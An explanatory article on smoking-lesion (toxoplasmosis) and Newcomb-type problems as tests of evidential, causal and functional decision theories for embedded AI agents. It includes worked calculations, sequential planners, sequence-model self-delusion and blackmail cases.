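# Smoking-lesion problems in the design of AI agents' decision procedures

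## The toxoplasmosis problem and two rules for choosing

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Smoking-lesion problems, which philosophers also call medical Newcomb problems, are among its best-known test cases. In each, a hidden condition makes people more likely to act in a certain way and separately harms them, so the act is a sign of the harm but does not cause it. The two main theories of rational choice disagree about whether a sensible agent should avoid the act. Since at least 2010, researchers have used such cases to test proposed rules for how an artificial agent should choose.

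In one version of the problem, a parasite makes its hosts ill and also draws them to cats. Somebody hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot infect anyone, so the choice has no effect on whether the agent has the parasite. But infected people pet kittens more often than healthy people do, so if the agent pets the kitten, that is evidence that it is infected. Should it therefore avoid petting the kitten?

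### From cigarettes to cats

The older name comes from a defense of tobacco. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that when the high cancer rates among smokers became widely known in the 1950s, cigarette companies promoted another explanation, that some people have genes that cause both a desire to smoke and cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher proposed much the same thing. *Causation, mediation and explanation* points out that the rapid rise in lung cancer over the years effectively refuted his idea.

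Philosophers kept the discarded hypothesis as a thought experiment, replacing the genes with a lesion. But readers have to ignore the fact that smoking does cause cancer, so Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, used chewing gum and throat abscesses instead in *Timeless Decision Theory*. Alex Altair introduced cats in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, a report that MIRI (2013) announced in April of that year. The act in Altair's version was adoring cats in general. Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2018) also found the smoking story confusing, so in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, first published in 2015, they kept Altair's name for the problem and gave the agent a kitten.

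The parasite, *Toxoplasma gondii*, is real, and about a quarter of people worldwide have antibodies to it. Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) found in *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour* that infected rats spent more time than uninfected ones in places that smelled of cat urine. The evidence in humans is weaker, and *toxoplasmosis dilemma*, a page on the forum LessWrong, warns that the studies linking infection to a love of cats may have failed to replicate. The puzzle doesn't depend on those studies, but it does have to assume that the kitten can't pass on the parasite, as real cats can.

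### The evidential rule and the causal rule

Under both theories, an agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

Everitt and colleagues set it out with three variables. The agent takes an action a. It then observes a result e, and the result fixes its utility. Behind both stands a hidden state s, the part of the environment that the agent cannot observe when it chooses and that may influence both what it does and what comes of it. In the kitten case s is either "infected" or "healthy". A causal graph is a drawing with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here arrows run from s to a, from s to e and from a to e. No arrow runs from a back to s, because petting does not infect. The probability of any combination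 is then a product with one factor for each node:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

P(s) is how common the infection is. P(a | s) is how likely an infected or a healthy agent is to pet. P(e | s, a) is how likely each result is, given the agent's health and act.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule: choose the act with the highest expected utility given that you perform it. The agent supposes that it has petted the kitten, treats that as news, revises all its beliefs accordingly (including those about its own health) and asks how good the world now looks. The probability of each result is then

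P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

where the sum runs over the hidden states.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule: choose the act with the highest expected utility when only what the act causes may vary with it. Philosophers have written this down in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes versions by Robert Stalnaker, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis, among others, and they give the same advice wherever their background assumptions hold. Everitt and colleagues take Skyrms's version and express it with the do-operator, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside. Writing do(a) cuts every arrow that leads into a. It is as if an experimenter had flipped a coin and made the agent pet the kitten: infection would have had no hand in the petting, so the petting would be no clue to infection. The factor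 P(a | s) drops out of the product, which leaves

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The two formulas differ only in their last factor. An evidential agent weights each hidden state by P(s | a), its probability given the act, while a causal agent uses P(s), its probability before the act. Causal theorists argue that an act under the agent's control should not change the agent's beliefs about things the act cannot affect. Evidential theorists can answer that if infected and healthy agents pet at different rates, then petting is evidence about infection, whatever the causal relationship.

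### The kitten in numbers

Everitt and colleagues assume that half of all agents have the parasite. An infected agent pets the kitten with probability 0.8 and an uninfected one with probability 0.2. Illness subtracts 10 units of utility and petting adds 1.

| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | −9 | 1 |
| Leave it alone | −10 | 0 |

Petting is better by 1 in both columns. In the language of the field, it dominates.

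To apply EDT we need the chance of infection given each act. Out of 100 agents, 50 are infected and 40 of those pet; the other 50 are healthy and 10 of those pet. So 40 of the 50 who pet are infected, or 0.8. Of the 50 who abstain, 10 are infected, or 0.2. The expected utilities under EDT are

petting: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

abstaining: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

Under CDT the chance of infection stays at 0.5 for both acts:

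petting: 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4

abstaining: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

The evidential agent leaves the kitten alone and the causal agent pets it.

Both pairs of numbers are correct for the hundred agents. Those who abstain do better on average, by 5 units, because fewer of them are ill. But abstaining is not why fewer of them are ill, and each of them would have gained 1 unit by petting. The causal figures instead give the average if somebody made all hundred pet (−4) or took all the kittens away (−5).

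Altair worked out the general case. An EDT agent indulges its liking for cats only if

pleasure ÷ harm > P(ill | indulge) − P(ill | abstain)

With the figures above, the left side is 0.1 and the right side 0.6, so the evidential agent doesn't pet. It would do so only if the correlation were very weak. The two sides would be equal if infected agents petted 55% of the time and healthy ones 45%. The LessWrong version sets 1,000 units of pleasure against 10 million of harm, so a rise in the chance of infection from 10% to 20% is far more than enough to stop an EDT agent from petting the kitten. CDT has no such threshold, because under CDT petting comes out ahead by exactly the pleasure of petting, however strong the correlation. Altair objects more to EDT having a threshold at all than to where it lies.

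*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gets the same −7 and −2 for smoking. It points out that, awkwardly, EDT with these probabilities advises quitting whether cigarettes cause cancer or merely reveal a gene for it. In the second case, the smoker gives up a pleasure only to hide evidence of the gene. Most decision theorists have counted this in favor of CDT. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent aware of its own urge to smoke already has that evidence, so giving in to the urge adds none.

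### Newcomb's problem

CDT handles the toxoplasmosis problem easily but has trouble with Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

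Everitt and colleagues model this with the same graph, but the hidden state is now the content of the opaque box. The agent's choice cannot change that content but carries information about it, because the predictor's forecast tracks what the agent will do. Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time and the box is as likely to be full as empty. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Under CDT, the figures are $500,000 and $501,000. Taking both boxes dominates, just as petting does, because it yields an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. With these payoffs, an EDT agent takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

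So EDT again picks the act that would be the best news, and CDT again picks the act with the best effects. But many people who would readily pet the kitten would also give up the $1,000 and take one box, because nearly everyone who does so ends up a millionaire. Everitt and colleagues side with them. Causal theorists answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and that a friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. Philosophers lean modestly toward two boxes. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4% favored taking both and 21.3% favored taking one. Nozick also favored two boxes, but in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he conceded that the dominant act is less clearly right here than in the medical cases. Neither EDT nor CDT recommends both petting the kitten and taking one box, so neither satisfies people who share both intuitions.

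There is some reason to think the two intuitions track a real difference and aren't just inconsistent. Yudkowsky asks what a causal agent would want to commit to in advance. Before the predictor makes its forecast, a CDT agent would gladly bind itself to take one box, since this would cause the predictor to put in the million. The same agent has no motive to bind itself to refuse chewing gum or kittens, because no such commitment removes a gene or a parasite. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper held that the two sorts of problem have the same structure. The one-shot graph supports their view, but it leaves out any decision made before the hidden state is settled.

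### Agents inside their own world

Most AI research can ignore these issues. It usually models an artificial agent as a program that is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. This model is accurate for a chess program. The board holds no information about the program except the moves it has made, so the program learns nothing about the board from its choice of move beyond that move's effects.

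This picture fails for an embedded agent, which is part of the environment it reasons about. The machine that runs the program is a physical object, and facts about the machine that the program cannot observe may affect both the program's choices and their results. For example, a space probe might have a damaged memory chip that makes it favor one maneuver and will later knock out its radio, whatever the probe does. A probe that finds itself choosing the maneuver has some evidence that its radio will fail. This is the same problem as the kitten case, with the chip in place of the parasite. Everitt and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which looking at cat pictures online may be a means of procrastinating and also evidence that the air in the room is bad.

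Programs are also easier to copy and inspect than people. Two agents that run the same source code tend to choose alike, so each one's choice is evidence about the other's. A rival or overseer with access to an agent's code can predict it far better than an employer can predict an employee. A case of this kind only requires that P(s | a) differ from P(s) for some state s that the act a does not affect. People already face many such cases. Spouses guess at each other's faithfulness, and parents at their children's intentions, imperfectly but better than chance.

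The instruction to "maximize expected utility" is incomplete. Leonard Savage's classical theory starts from a given probability of each result for each act, but an embedded agent has at least two candidates for that probability, P(e | a) and P(e | do(a)). The designer has to choose one or find a third. If the agent plans several steps ahead, it must also decide whether its future acts count as evidence.

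Researchers have since asked the same question about agents that learn their behavior from rewards instead of calculating it from a rule. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied how such learning algorithms behave in this family of problems. They noted that decision theorists had examined the problems at length, but that the reinforcement learning literature had barely touched them.

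## The case against evidential planning: Everitt, Leike and Hutter

The kitten problem involves a single choice. An agent that makes many choices also has to decide, when planning its next act, whether to treat its later acts as evidence. Everitt and colleagues extended EDT and CDT to such agents. They found that EDT becomes two different rules when there is more than one step, while CDT remains a single rule, and they concluded that neither theory is good enough.

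### An agent that predicts itself

In their model, the agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent acts, observes a result and receives its utility. The history, h, is the record so far, and a policy, π, is a rule that gives an act for every history the agent might observe. The agent lives for a fixed number of steps and cares only about its total utility over them. The fixed end keeps its plans stable, because the agent can work backward from the last step and adopt only plans that it will still want to carry out. An agent that always looked ten steps ahead might abandon a plan even when everything went as expected, because its horizon would have moved.

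The hidden state s is settled before the agent acts and can influence every later act and result. The agent doesn't know s or its own future acts, but it has a model of the environment that includes itself. For each hidden state and history, the model gives a probability for every result and for every act the agent could take, such as the 0.8 probability that an infected agent pets the kitten. No act may have probability zero, because the agent evaluates an act by conditioning on performing it, and conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero.

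The agent's policy is deterministic, so its action in any given situation is certain, yet its model of itself must leave that action uncertain. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent, because they want to study bad planning rather than bad modeling. This is a large assumption, because an agent that pets every kitten it meets does not pet with probability 0.8 or 0.2 depending on its own health.

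### Three planners

All three planners score an act by taking each possible result, adding its utility to the value of continuing from there, and weighting the sum by the result's probability. They differ in which probability they use.

Sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT) conditions on the history and the next act:

P(e | h, a) = Σ P(e | s, h, a) · P(s | h, a)

Sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT) conditions on everything the policy prescribes until the end of the agent's life:

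P(e | h, π) = Σ P(e | s, h, π) · P(s | h, π)

Sequential causal decision theory (SCDT) intervenes on the next act:

P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, h, a) · P(s | h)

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent updates on "what I do next" under one evidential theory and on "the kind of agent I am" under the other. The two theories are equivalent when only one step remains.

The history h includes the agent's past acts, so all three planners treat those acts as evidence. An SCDT agent that has just petted a kitten will conclude that it is 80% likely to be infected. While it is still deciding whether to pet the kitten, however, it does not count the act as evidence of infection.

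Everitt and colleagues prove that a fourth planner that intervened on the whole policy would be identical to SCDT (their Proposition 7). An act set by intervention carries no information about the hidden state, and a later act cannot cause an earlier result, so including the agent's later acts does not change the probability of the next result.

An agent that dislikes rain cannot use SPEDT to make rain improbable by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rains, though SPEDT may seem to allow this. Once it was raining, the agent would usually have something better to do and would drop the plan. SPEDT allows only plans that the agent would still carry out when the time came.

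### The kitten and the doctor

To separate SAEDT from SPEDT, Everitt and colleagues added a doctor to the toxoplasmosis problem. Each agent can begin by taking a treatment that lowers its utility by 4 but removes any risk of illness. Without the treatment, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill. The infection rate, the petting rates and the other utilities are the same as in the one-shot problem.

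Neither evidential agent would pet a kitten, so each effectively chooses between seeing the doctor, which is worth −4, and staying at home without petting one.

For SAEDT, staying at home is not evidence of anything, because the model makes infected and healthy agents equally likely to skip the doctor. The chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the chance of meeting one is 0.6. An agent that meets a kitten and leaves it alone has only a 1 in 21 chance of being infected. Staying at home is therefore worth

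0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) = −30/7, or about −4.3

and the SAEDT agent goes to the doctor.

SPEDT conditions on the whole plan, including the part about not petting. In the paper's calculation this cuts the chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten from 0.4 to 10/31 and raises the chance of a kitten to 21/31. Staying at home is now worth

10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (1/21) × (−10) = −110/31, or about −3.5

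and the SPEDT agent stays at home. Everitt and colleagues explain that it knows it would leave a kitten alone and takes this as a sign of health. If so, an agent that treats its plans as evidence can skip a worthwhile treatment because it intends to behave as healthy agents do.

### Checking the example

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on a quirk of the setup. An infected agent that meets no kitten has nothing left to decide, but the formal model requires an act at every step. The paper's appendix therefore gives this agent a second act that has no effect, with probability ½ for each of its two options. The policy specifies one of these options, so when SPEDT conditions on the policy, it excludes the half of the cases with an infected agent and no kitten in which the agent takes the other option.

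The following recalculation, which is not in the paper, removes that act. Suppose 100 agents skip the doctor, 50 of them infected and 50 healthy. Of the infected agents, 40 meet no kitten and 10 meet one; 2 of those 10 leave it alone. All 50 healthy agents meet a kitten, and 40 leave it alone.

| Agents whose acts fit the plan | Infected, no kitten | Infected, left kitten alone | Healthy, left kitten alone | Share infected | Value of staying home |
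|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the meaningless act | 20 | 2 | 40 | 22/62 | −3.5 |
| Without it | 40 | 2 | 40 | 42/82 | −5.1 |

Without the meaningless act, staying at home is worth −210/41, or about −5.1, to the SPEDT agent, so it sees the doctor too. The two evidential planners still differ, but now SPEDT is willing to pay more for the doctor than SAEDT is. If the doctor charged 4.6, only SPEDT would pay.

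This happens because SPEDT, by definition, conditions on the agent's acts matching the policy in the history that actually unfolds. An agent that never meets a kitten trivially matches "don't pet". Most infected agents never meet one, so matching that policy is, if anything, a faint sign of infection (51% against 50%).

The verbal explanation works only if the agent conditions instead on what it would do if it met a kitten. Suppose that each agent has a fixed disposition to pet or not to pet, and that 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones are petters. Then only 20% of non-petters are infected, staying at home is worth −2, and an agent that conditions on its disposition does skip the doctor. So the worry about such agents is coherent, but SPEDT doesn't capture it. A framework that Everitt later worked on could. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott,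 Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the agent's decision rule its own node in the causal graph, separate from the decision, so that an agent can condition on the rule itself.

### Five problems and the standard of winning

Everitt and colleagues programmed the three planners and compared their choices in five problems. The table gives the published results. By the recalculation above, the entry for SPEDT in the last row should be "see doctor, don't pet".

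| Problem | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | don't sign, one box | don't sign, one box | sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a look inside | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | see doctor, don't pet | no doctor, don't pet | see doctor, pet |

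The contract costs $300,000 to sign and fines the agent $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Evidential agents expect to take one box anyway, so they see no reason to pay. An SCDT agent signs if it can do so before the predictor makes its forecast. The contract makes taking one box the agent's best option, so the predictor foresees this and fills the box. The agent gets $700,000 instead of an expected $501,000.

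The evidential agents refuse to look inside the opaque box, even though looking is free. Once they knew what was in it, their choice would no longer be evidence about its contents, and they would take both boxes. For SAEDT, looking lowers the expected payoff from $990,000 to $501,000, so the agent would pay a large sum to avoid looking.

Everitt and colleagues propose judging the planners by "whether you win", meaning whether you get the most utility. By this standard, they argue, the causal planner falls short in the Newcomb problems and the evidential planners fall short in the toxoplasmosis problems, so neither theory is the final answer. They add that both theories, as formalized in the paper, leave out logical links between programs that run the same code.

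Everitt and colleagues measure winning inconsistently. They favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem because agents that do so end up richer on average. By that measure, agents that don't pet the kitten win the one-shot kitten problem, averaging −2 against −7 for those that do. But Everitt and colleagues favor petting because it yields more utility, which is true only with each agent's health held fixed. EDT wins both problems if we compare averages, and CDT wins both if we hold the hidden state fixed.

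A different standard does support their mixed verdict. Suppose a designer installs the same rule in a large batch of agents, and we compare rules by how the batch fares. One-boxing and petting do better, as they do under Yudkowsky's question about advance commitments, because the predictor reacts to the rule and the parasite doesn't. But this standard undermines the example in another way. If every agent in the batch pets, petting reveals nothing about infection, so the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that led EDT to the wrong choice must describe agents that choose in some other way.

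Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who work on AI safety, make a more general criticism of the appeal to winning in the forum post *Winning isn't enough*. They argue that "winning" offers very little guidance in choosing between decision theories, and suggest that some uses of the term just restate an intuition about which behavior is correct. They mention people who favor CDT because they feel that refusing to pay in a certain blackmail case "wins". The verdict that petting wins also seems to restate an intuition, at least until somebody specifies what to hold fixed.

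The conclusion that neither theory is final can be supported without the kitten version. MacDermott and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. CDT and EDT agents both take both boxes, so the million is rarely there, and they average $11,000. Agents that had committed beforehand to leaving the $1,000 would average $990,010. Comparing average payoffs therefore counts against both theories. The same paper lists the smoking lesion among problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined. Everitt, one of its co-authors, had relied on the kitten version in his 2015 paper with Leike and Hutter to show that EDT is not generally superior.

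### Where to put the uncertainty

Everitt and colleagues point out that SCDT has a weakness too. Its choices depend on which uncertain facts the modeler assigns to the hidden state and which to chance.

Suppose the model of the kitten example leaves out infection. Illness is now treated as randomness in the environment, with probability 0.8 for an agent that pets and 0.2 for one that abstains. The probabilities an observer could check by watching agents and their results are the same as before. The evidential planners use only these probabilities, so their choices don't change. The causal planner's choice does change, because the model no longer has an arrow from a hidden state to the act for the do-operator to cut. P(e | do(a)) therefore equals P(e | a), and SCDT leaves the kitten alone because it now values petting at −7 and abstaining at −2.

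Everitt and colleagues show that this works in general. Any model can be collapsed into one that has a single hidden state and the same observable probabilities, and in the collapsed model SCDT always agrees with SAEDT. SPEDT may still differ from both, because it also conditions on future acts. Everitt and colleagues leave open how a modeler should decide what belongs in the hidden state.

This is a practical difficulty for a designer, because a causal planner pets the kitten only if someone has told it, or it has discovered, that a parasite causes both the petting and the illness. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an evidential agent can estimate its probabilities by watching similar agents decide, while a causal agent needs something like a randomized trial, in which an experimenter assigns acts to similar agents. In a Newcomb problem, the predictor must also be unable to foresee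 the assignment.

This is one reason some recent work uses evidential decision theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds a theory of embedded agents on sequential action-evidential decision theory, which Everitt and colleagues called SAEDT. The paper adopts this rule because evidential agents can cooperate in ways that causal agents cannot, and because today's large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions.

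### Sequence models that misread their own acts

A sequence model, such as a language model, learns from records to predict what comes next, and it becomes a kind of agent when it acts on its own predictions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, including Everitt and Hutter, showed in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) that this can go wrong in a way closely related to the kitten problem.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. When the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random, treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, though the true chance is ½. To fix this, Ortega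 and colleagues treat the model's own acts as interventions, using the do-operator, and condition only on what it observes. The prediction then stays at ½ until the box is open.

They also tried a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. In three runs of twenty rounds, a model that conditioned on its own pulls settled on a wrong arm twice. In three runs where the model treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end. The conditioning model can settle on a wrong arm because each pull multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. If the pull pays nothing, those odds are divided by 3, so even a losing pull doubles them.

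This resembles the evidential agent's mistake with the kitten, but here the model is wrong about where its own acts come from. The expert's knowledge caused the expert's choices and has no influence on the model's. In the toxoplasmosis problem, the parasite is assumed to influence the agent's choice, so the agent is right to believe that petting is a bad sign. If a real agent took the 0.8 and 0.2 from records of other agents that decide differently, however, it would be making the model's mistake and would be deluded in the way that Ortega and colleagues describe.

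Ortega and colleagues also go further than SCDT by treating past acts as interventions. An SCDT agent intervenes on its next act but afterward treats that act as evidence. Treating past acts as interventions is correct for a model that imitates an expert, but it would be wrong for an agent that really might have the parasite.

*Shaking the foundations* notes that the delusion hardly matters when the model's observations reveal the hidden facts, but can be serious when they don't and the model cannot gather more data. Training can prevent the delusion if an expert shows what it would have done in the situations the model gets into. How to prevent it using recordings alone was an open problem in 2021. Researchers on imitation learning have since come to treat the delusion as part of the wider problem of hidden common causes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*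 (2026) groups it with the familiar case of a driving program that learns to brake whenever the brake light on the dashboard is already on.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a second failure, which needs no hidden state. Suppose most players in the training data follow a strong chess sacrifice with a blunder. A model will correctly predict that the sacrifice is a sign of defeat, and will avoid the sacrifice even if it could play the follow-up well. The three planners of 2015 avoid this problem because they evaluate an act together with their own later acts, not those of the average player.

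Experiments on language models have found behavior consistent with this explanation, though they do not test it directly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this was also true of models with more than 200 billion parameters. A model that predicts text will continue as it began will predict more errors after a run of errors. Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards may have shifted these models from continuing the text toward succeeding at the task.

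Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, came closer to a real intervention. In 22 open-weight models, Armstrong fixed the model's answer to one yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this shifted its answer to another question about the same thing. The experimenter chose the first answer, so it carried no information about chess or the model's opinions, but it still shifted the second answer. Armstrong traced the effect to a single direction in each model's internal activity, and removing that direction left at most 17% of the shift. The main version of the experiment allows a more charitable reading, because it asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in a survey, and a first answer is reasonable evidence about which adult the model is supposed to be.

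## The case for a third theory: Soares, Fallenstein and functional decision theory

Everitt, Leike and Hutter used the kitten example to show that EDT can go wrong. A year earlier, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein (2014) of MIRI had rejected both EDT and CDT in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, using other examples. They wanted to define, in theory, the best act open to an agent, given a description of the agent and its world. They argued that anyone who cannot do this is probably not ready to build a practical program that approximates it.

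A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one act, which makes it difficult to compare that act with the alternatives. The program has to work out what would happen if it did something it will not do.

### Acts the agent will not take

An EDT agent compares acts by conditioning on each one. If it knows itself well enough to be certain it won't take an act, that act has probability zero and the agent can't condition on it. Everitt and colleagues assumed that this never happens. Soares and Fallenstein considered adding some uncertainty but found this unsatisfactory, because whatever makes the unlikely act possible may itself be bad news. In their example, an agent will almost certainly take a poor act, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disrupt its hardware. When it conditions on taking the best act, it concludes that it is damaged and would pay a significant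 sum for a reset, so the poor act looks better.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a numerical example of this. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise do, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose an EDT agent believes that it almost always takes $1, and so would take $100 only if a ray had hit it. It then values taking $100 at −$900, so it takes $1, and its belief remains true.

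The same reasoning supports the good habit. If the agent almost always takes $100, taking $1 is the sign of damage. So the example shows that EDT can keep an agent in a bad habit, but not that EDT would lead the agent into one.

### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a case that the tickle defense would not resolve. According to this defense, an agent aware of its own urge to smoke already has the bad news that smoking would give it. They called their case Evidential Blackmail.

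An artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market hears rumors about the CEO of a company it invests in. It puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4%, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty has the agent's source code and can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if it received a message asking for the money. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse, but not otherwise. The message explains this procedure but does not reveal whether there is a scandal.

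An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because if it pays there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal, just as leaving the kitten alone does nothing to cure an infection.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays when asked | message arrives, loses $100 million | no message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
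| Agent that refuses | no message, loses nothing | message arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The first figure is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, and the second is 0.004 × $150 million. Both agents suffer the scandal equally often.

This is a stronger case against EDT than the kitten problem, where agents that abstain at least do better on average. Here the agents that refuse to pay do better on average, and they do at least as well whether or not there is a scandal. Agents that pay do better only if we compare agents that have already received the message, which is the comparison an EDT agent makes.

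### Would a self-aware agent pay?

One reply applies the tickle defense anyway. Suppose the agent works out that it is the kind of agent that pays. Then the researcher must have predicted payment, so there is no scandal, and the agent may as well keep its money. But if it keeps its money, it is not the kind of agent that pays, which contradicts the argument's premise.

EDT's recommendation depends on what the agent believes conditional on refusing. In *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, Abram Demski (2017) had hoped to show that EDT and CDT agree for agents that know themselves well, but found that they still disagree here. Demski assumes that the agent knows its own policy but occasionally acts at random, so that all the conditional probabilities are defined. A perfect predictor foresees the random acts too, so even an agent that knows it normally pays will find that there is a scandal whenever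 it receives the message and refuses. The tickle defense would work if the researcher could foresee only the agent's inclination, because the inclination would then screen off the act from the scandal.

Some proposed designs would block the self-aware argument at its first step with a rule that if the agent can prove what it is about to do, it does something else. Such an agent cannot prove in advance that it will pay, but it knows that the researcher's forecast is correct, so it pays.

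With the original figures, an EDT agent pays only if the forecast is right more than about 99.8% of the time, by a calculation that is not in the paper. This assumes that the forecast is wrong equally often whatever the agent does and whether or not there is a scandal. With a worse predictor, too many of the messages that reach refusers would be mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story as XOR Blackmail, with a $1,000 demand and a possible $1 million termite infestation. If the chance of termites is also 0.4%, a predictor that is right about 53% of the time is enough to make an EDT agent pay.

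A better reply is to have the agent choose its policy before it learns anything. In the forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski points out that an EDT agent would then refuse to pay, because its policy is no evidence about the scandal and it compares a loss of $100.2 million with one of $0.6 million. Demski already wanted agents to choose policies in advance for other reasons, so he does not count blackmail as a reason to prefer CDT to EDT. Even an ordinary EDT agent would take precautions if it expected the researcher, perhaps by sending the researcher's messages to a spam folder, but it would still pay if a message got through.

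In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) offer a case without an exotic predictor. Kidnappers flip a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. John then goes through two rounds, and his memory is erased between them. In each round a light flashes red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, and green otherwise. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light flash red in any later round. He is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red, and he now sees red.

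If John does not pay, he should think torture 90% likely. If he does pay, he may be in the second round after an earlier green flash, in which case the evidence is balanced and the chance is 50%. His overall estimate is therefore between 50% and 90%, so EDT tells him to pay. But his dollar buys only a less informative light. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that their argument depends on how people should revise beliefs when they don't know which round they are in. Some philosophers accept a principle under which the argument fails.

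### Policies and logical counterfactuals

Soares and Fallenstein reject CDT because it does badly when two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other program cooperates, CDT assigns an expected value of 2p to cooperating and 2p + 1 to defecting, so both programs defect and get 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this calculation is wrong because it includes outcomes in which identical programs act differently.

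Soares and Fallenstein propose two changes. The first is policy selection, in which the agent picks the best policy and then follows it, whatever it observes. Suppose a researcher can release a virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, both EDT and CDT recommend paying. An agent that selects policies refuses, so the researcher never releases the virus.

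Policy selection is not enough for a causal agent if the researcher copied its code before it could commit itself. The agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect what the researcher learns from the copy, so it has no reason to commit to refusing. The second change deals with this by having the agent ask what would follow if its algorithm had a different output, rather than what would happen if its body acted differently. This kind of question is called a logical counterfactual. The copy contains the same algorithm, so its output changes too. Wei Dai had combined policy selection with logical counterfactuals in 2009 as updateless decision theory (UDT).

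Soares and Fallenstein say that no satisfactory formal version of this exists. One approach adds logical connections to a causal graph, but nobody knew how to build such a graph from a detailed description of the world. A program that did this would have to recognize its own algorithm even when it was written in another programming language, and deal with agents that only roughly imitate it.

Another approach searches for mathematical proofs that a given policy leads to a given outcome, starting with the best outcome. It fails for some very simple agents. For example, a program that always outputs "low" provably never outputs "medium", and a provably false assumption implies anything. The search can therefore "prove" that outputting "medium" leads to the best result, even if "high" is better. This problem does not arise when the search evaluates the algorithm that is running it, but the method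 still needs a proof for every policy it recommends, which is a serious limitation in a world with chance events.

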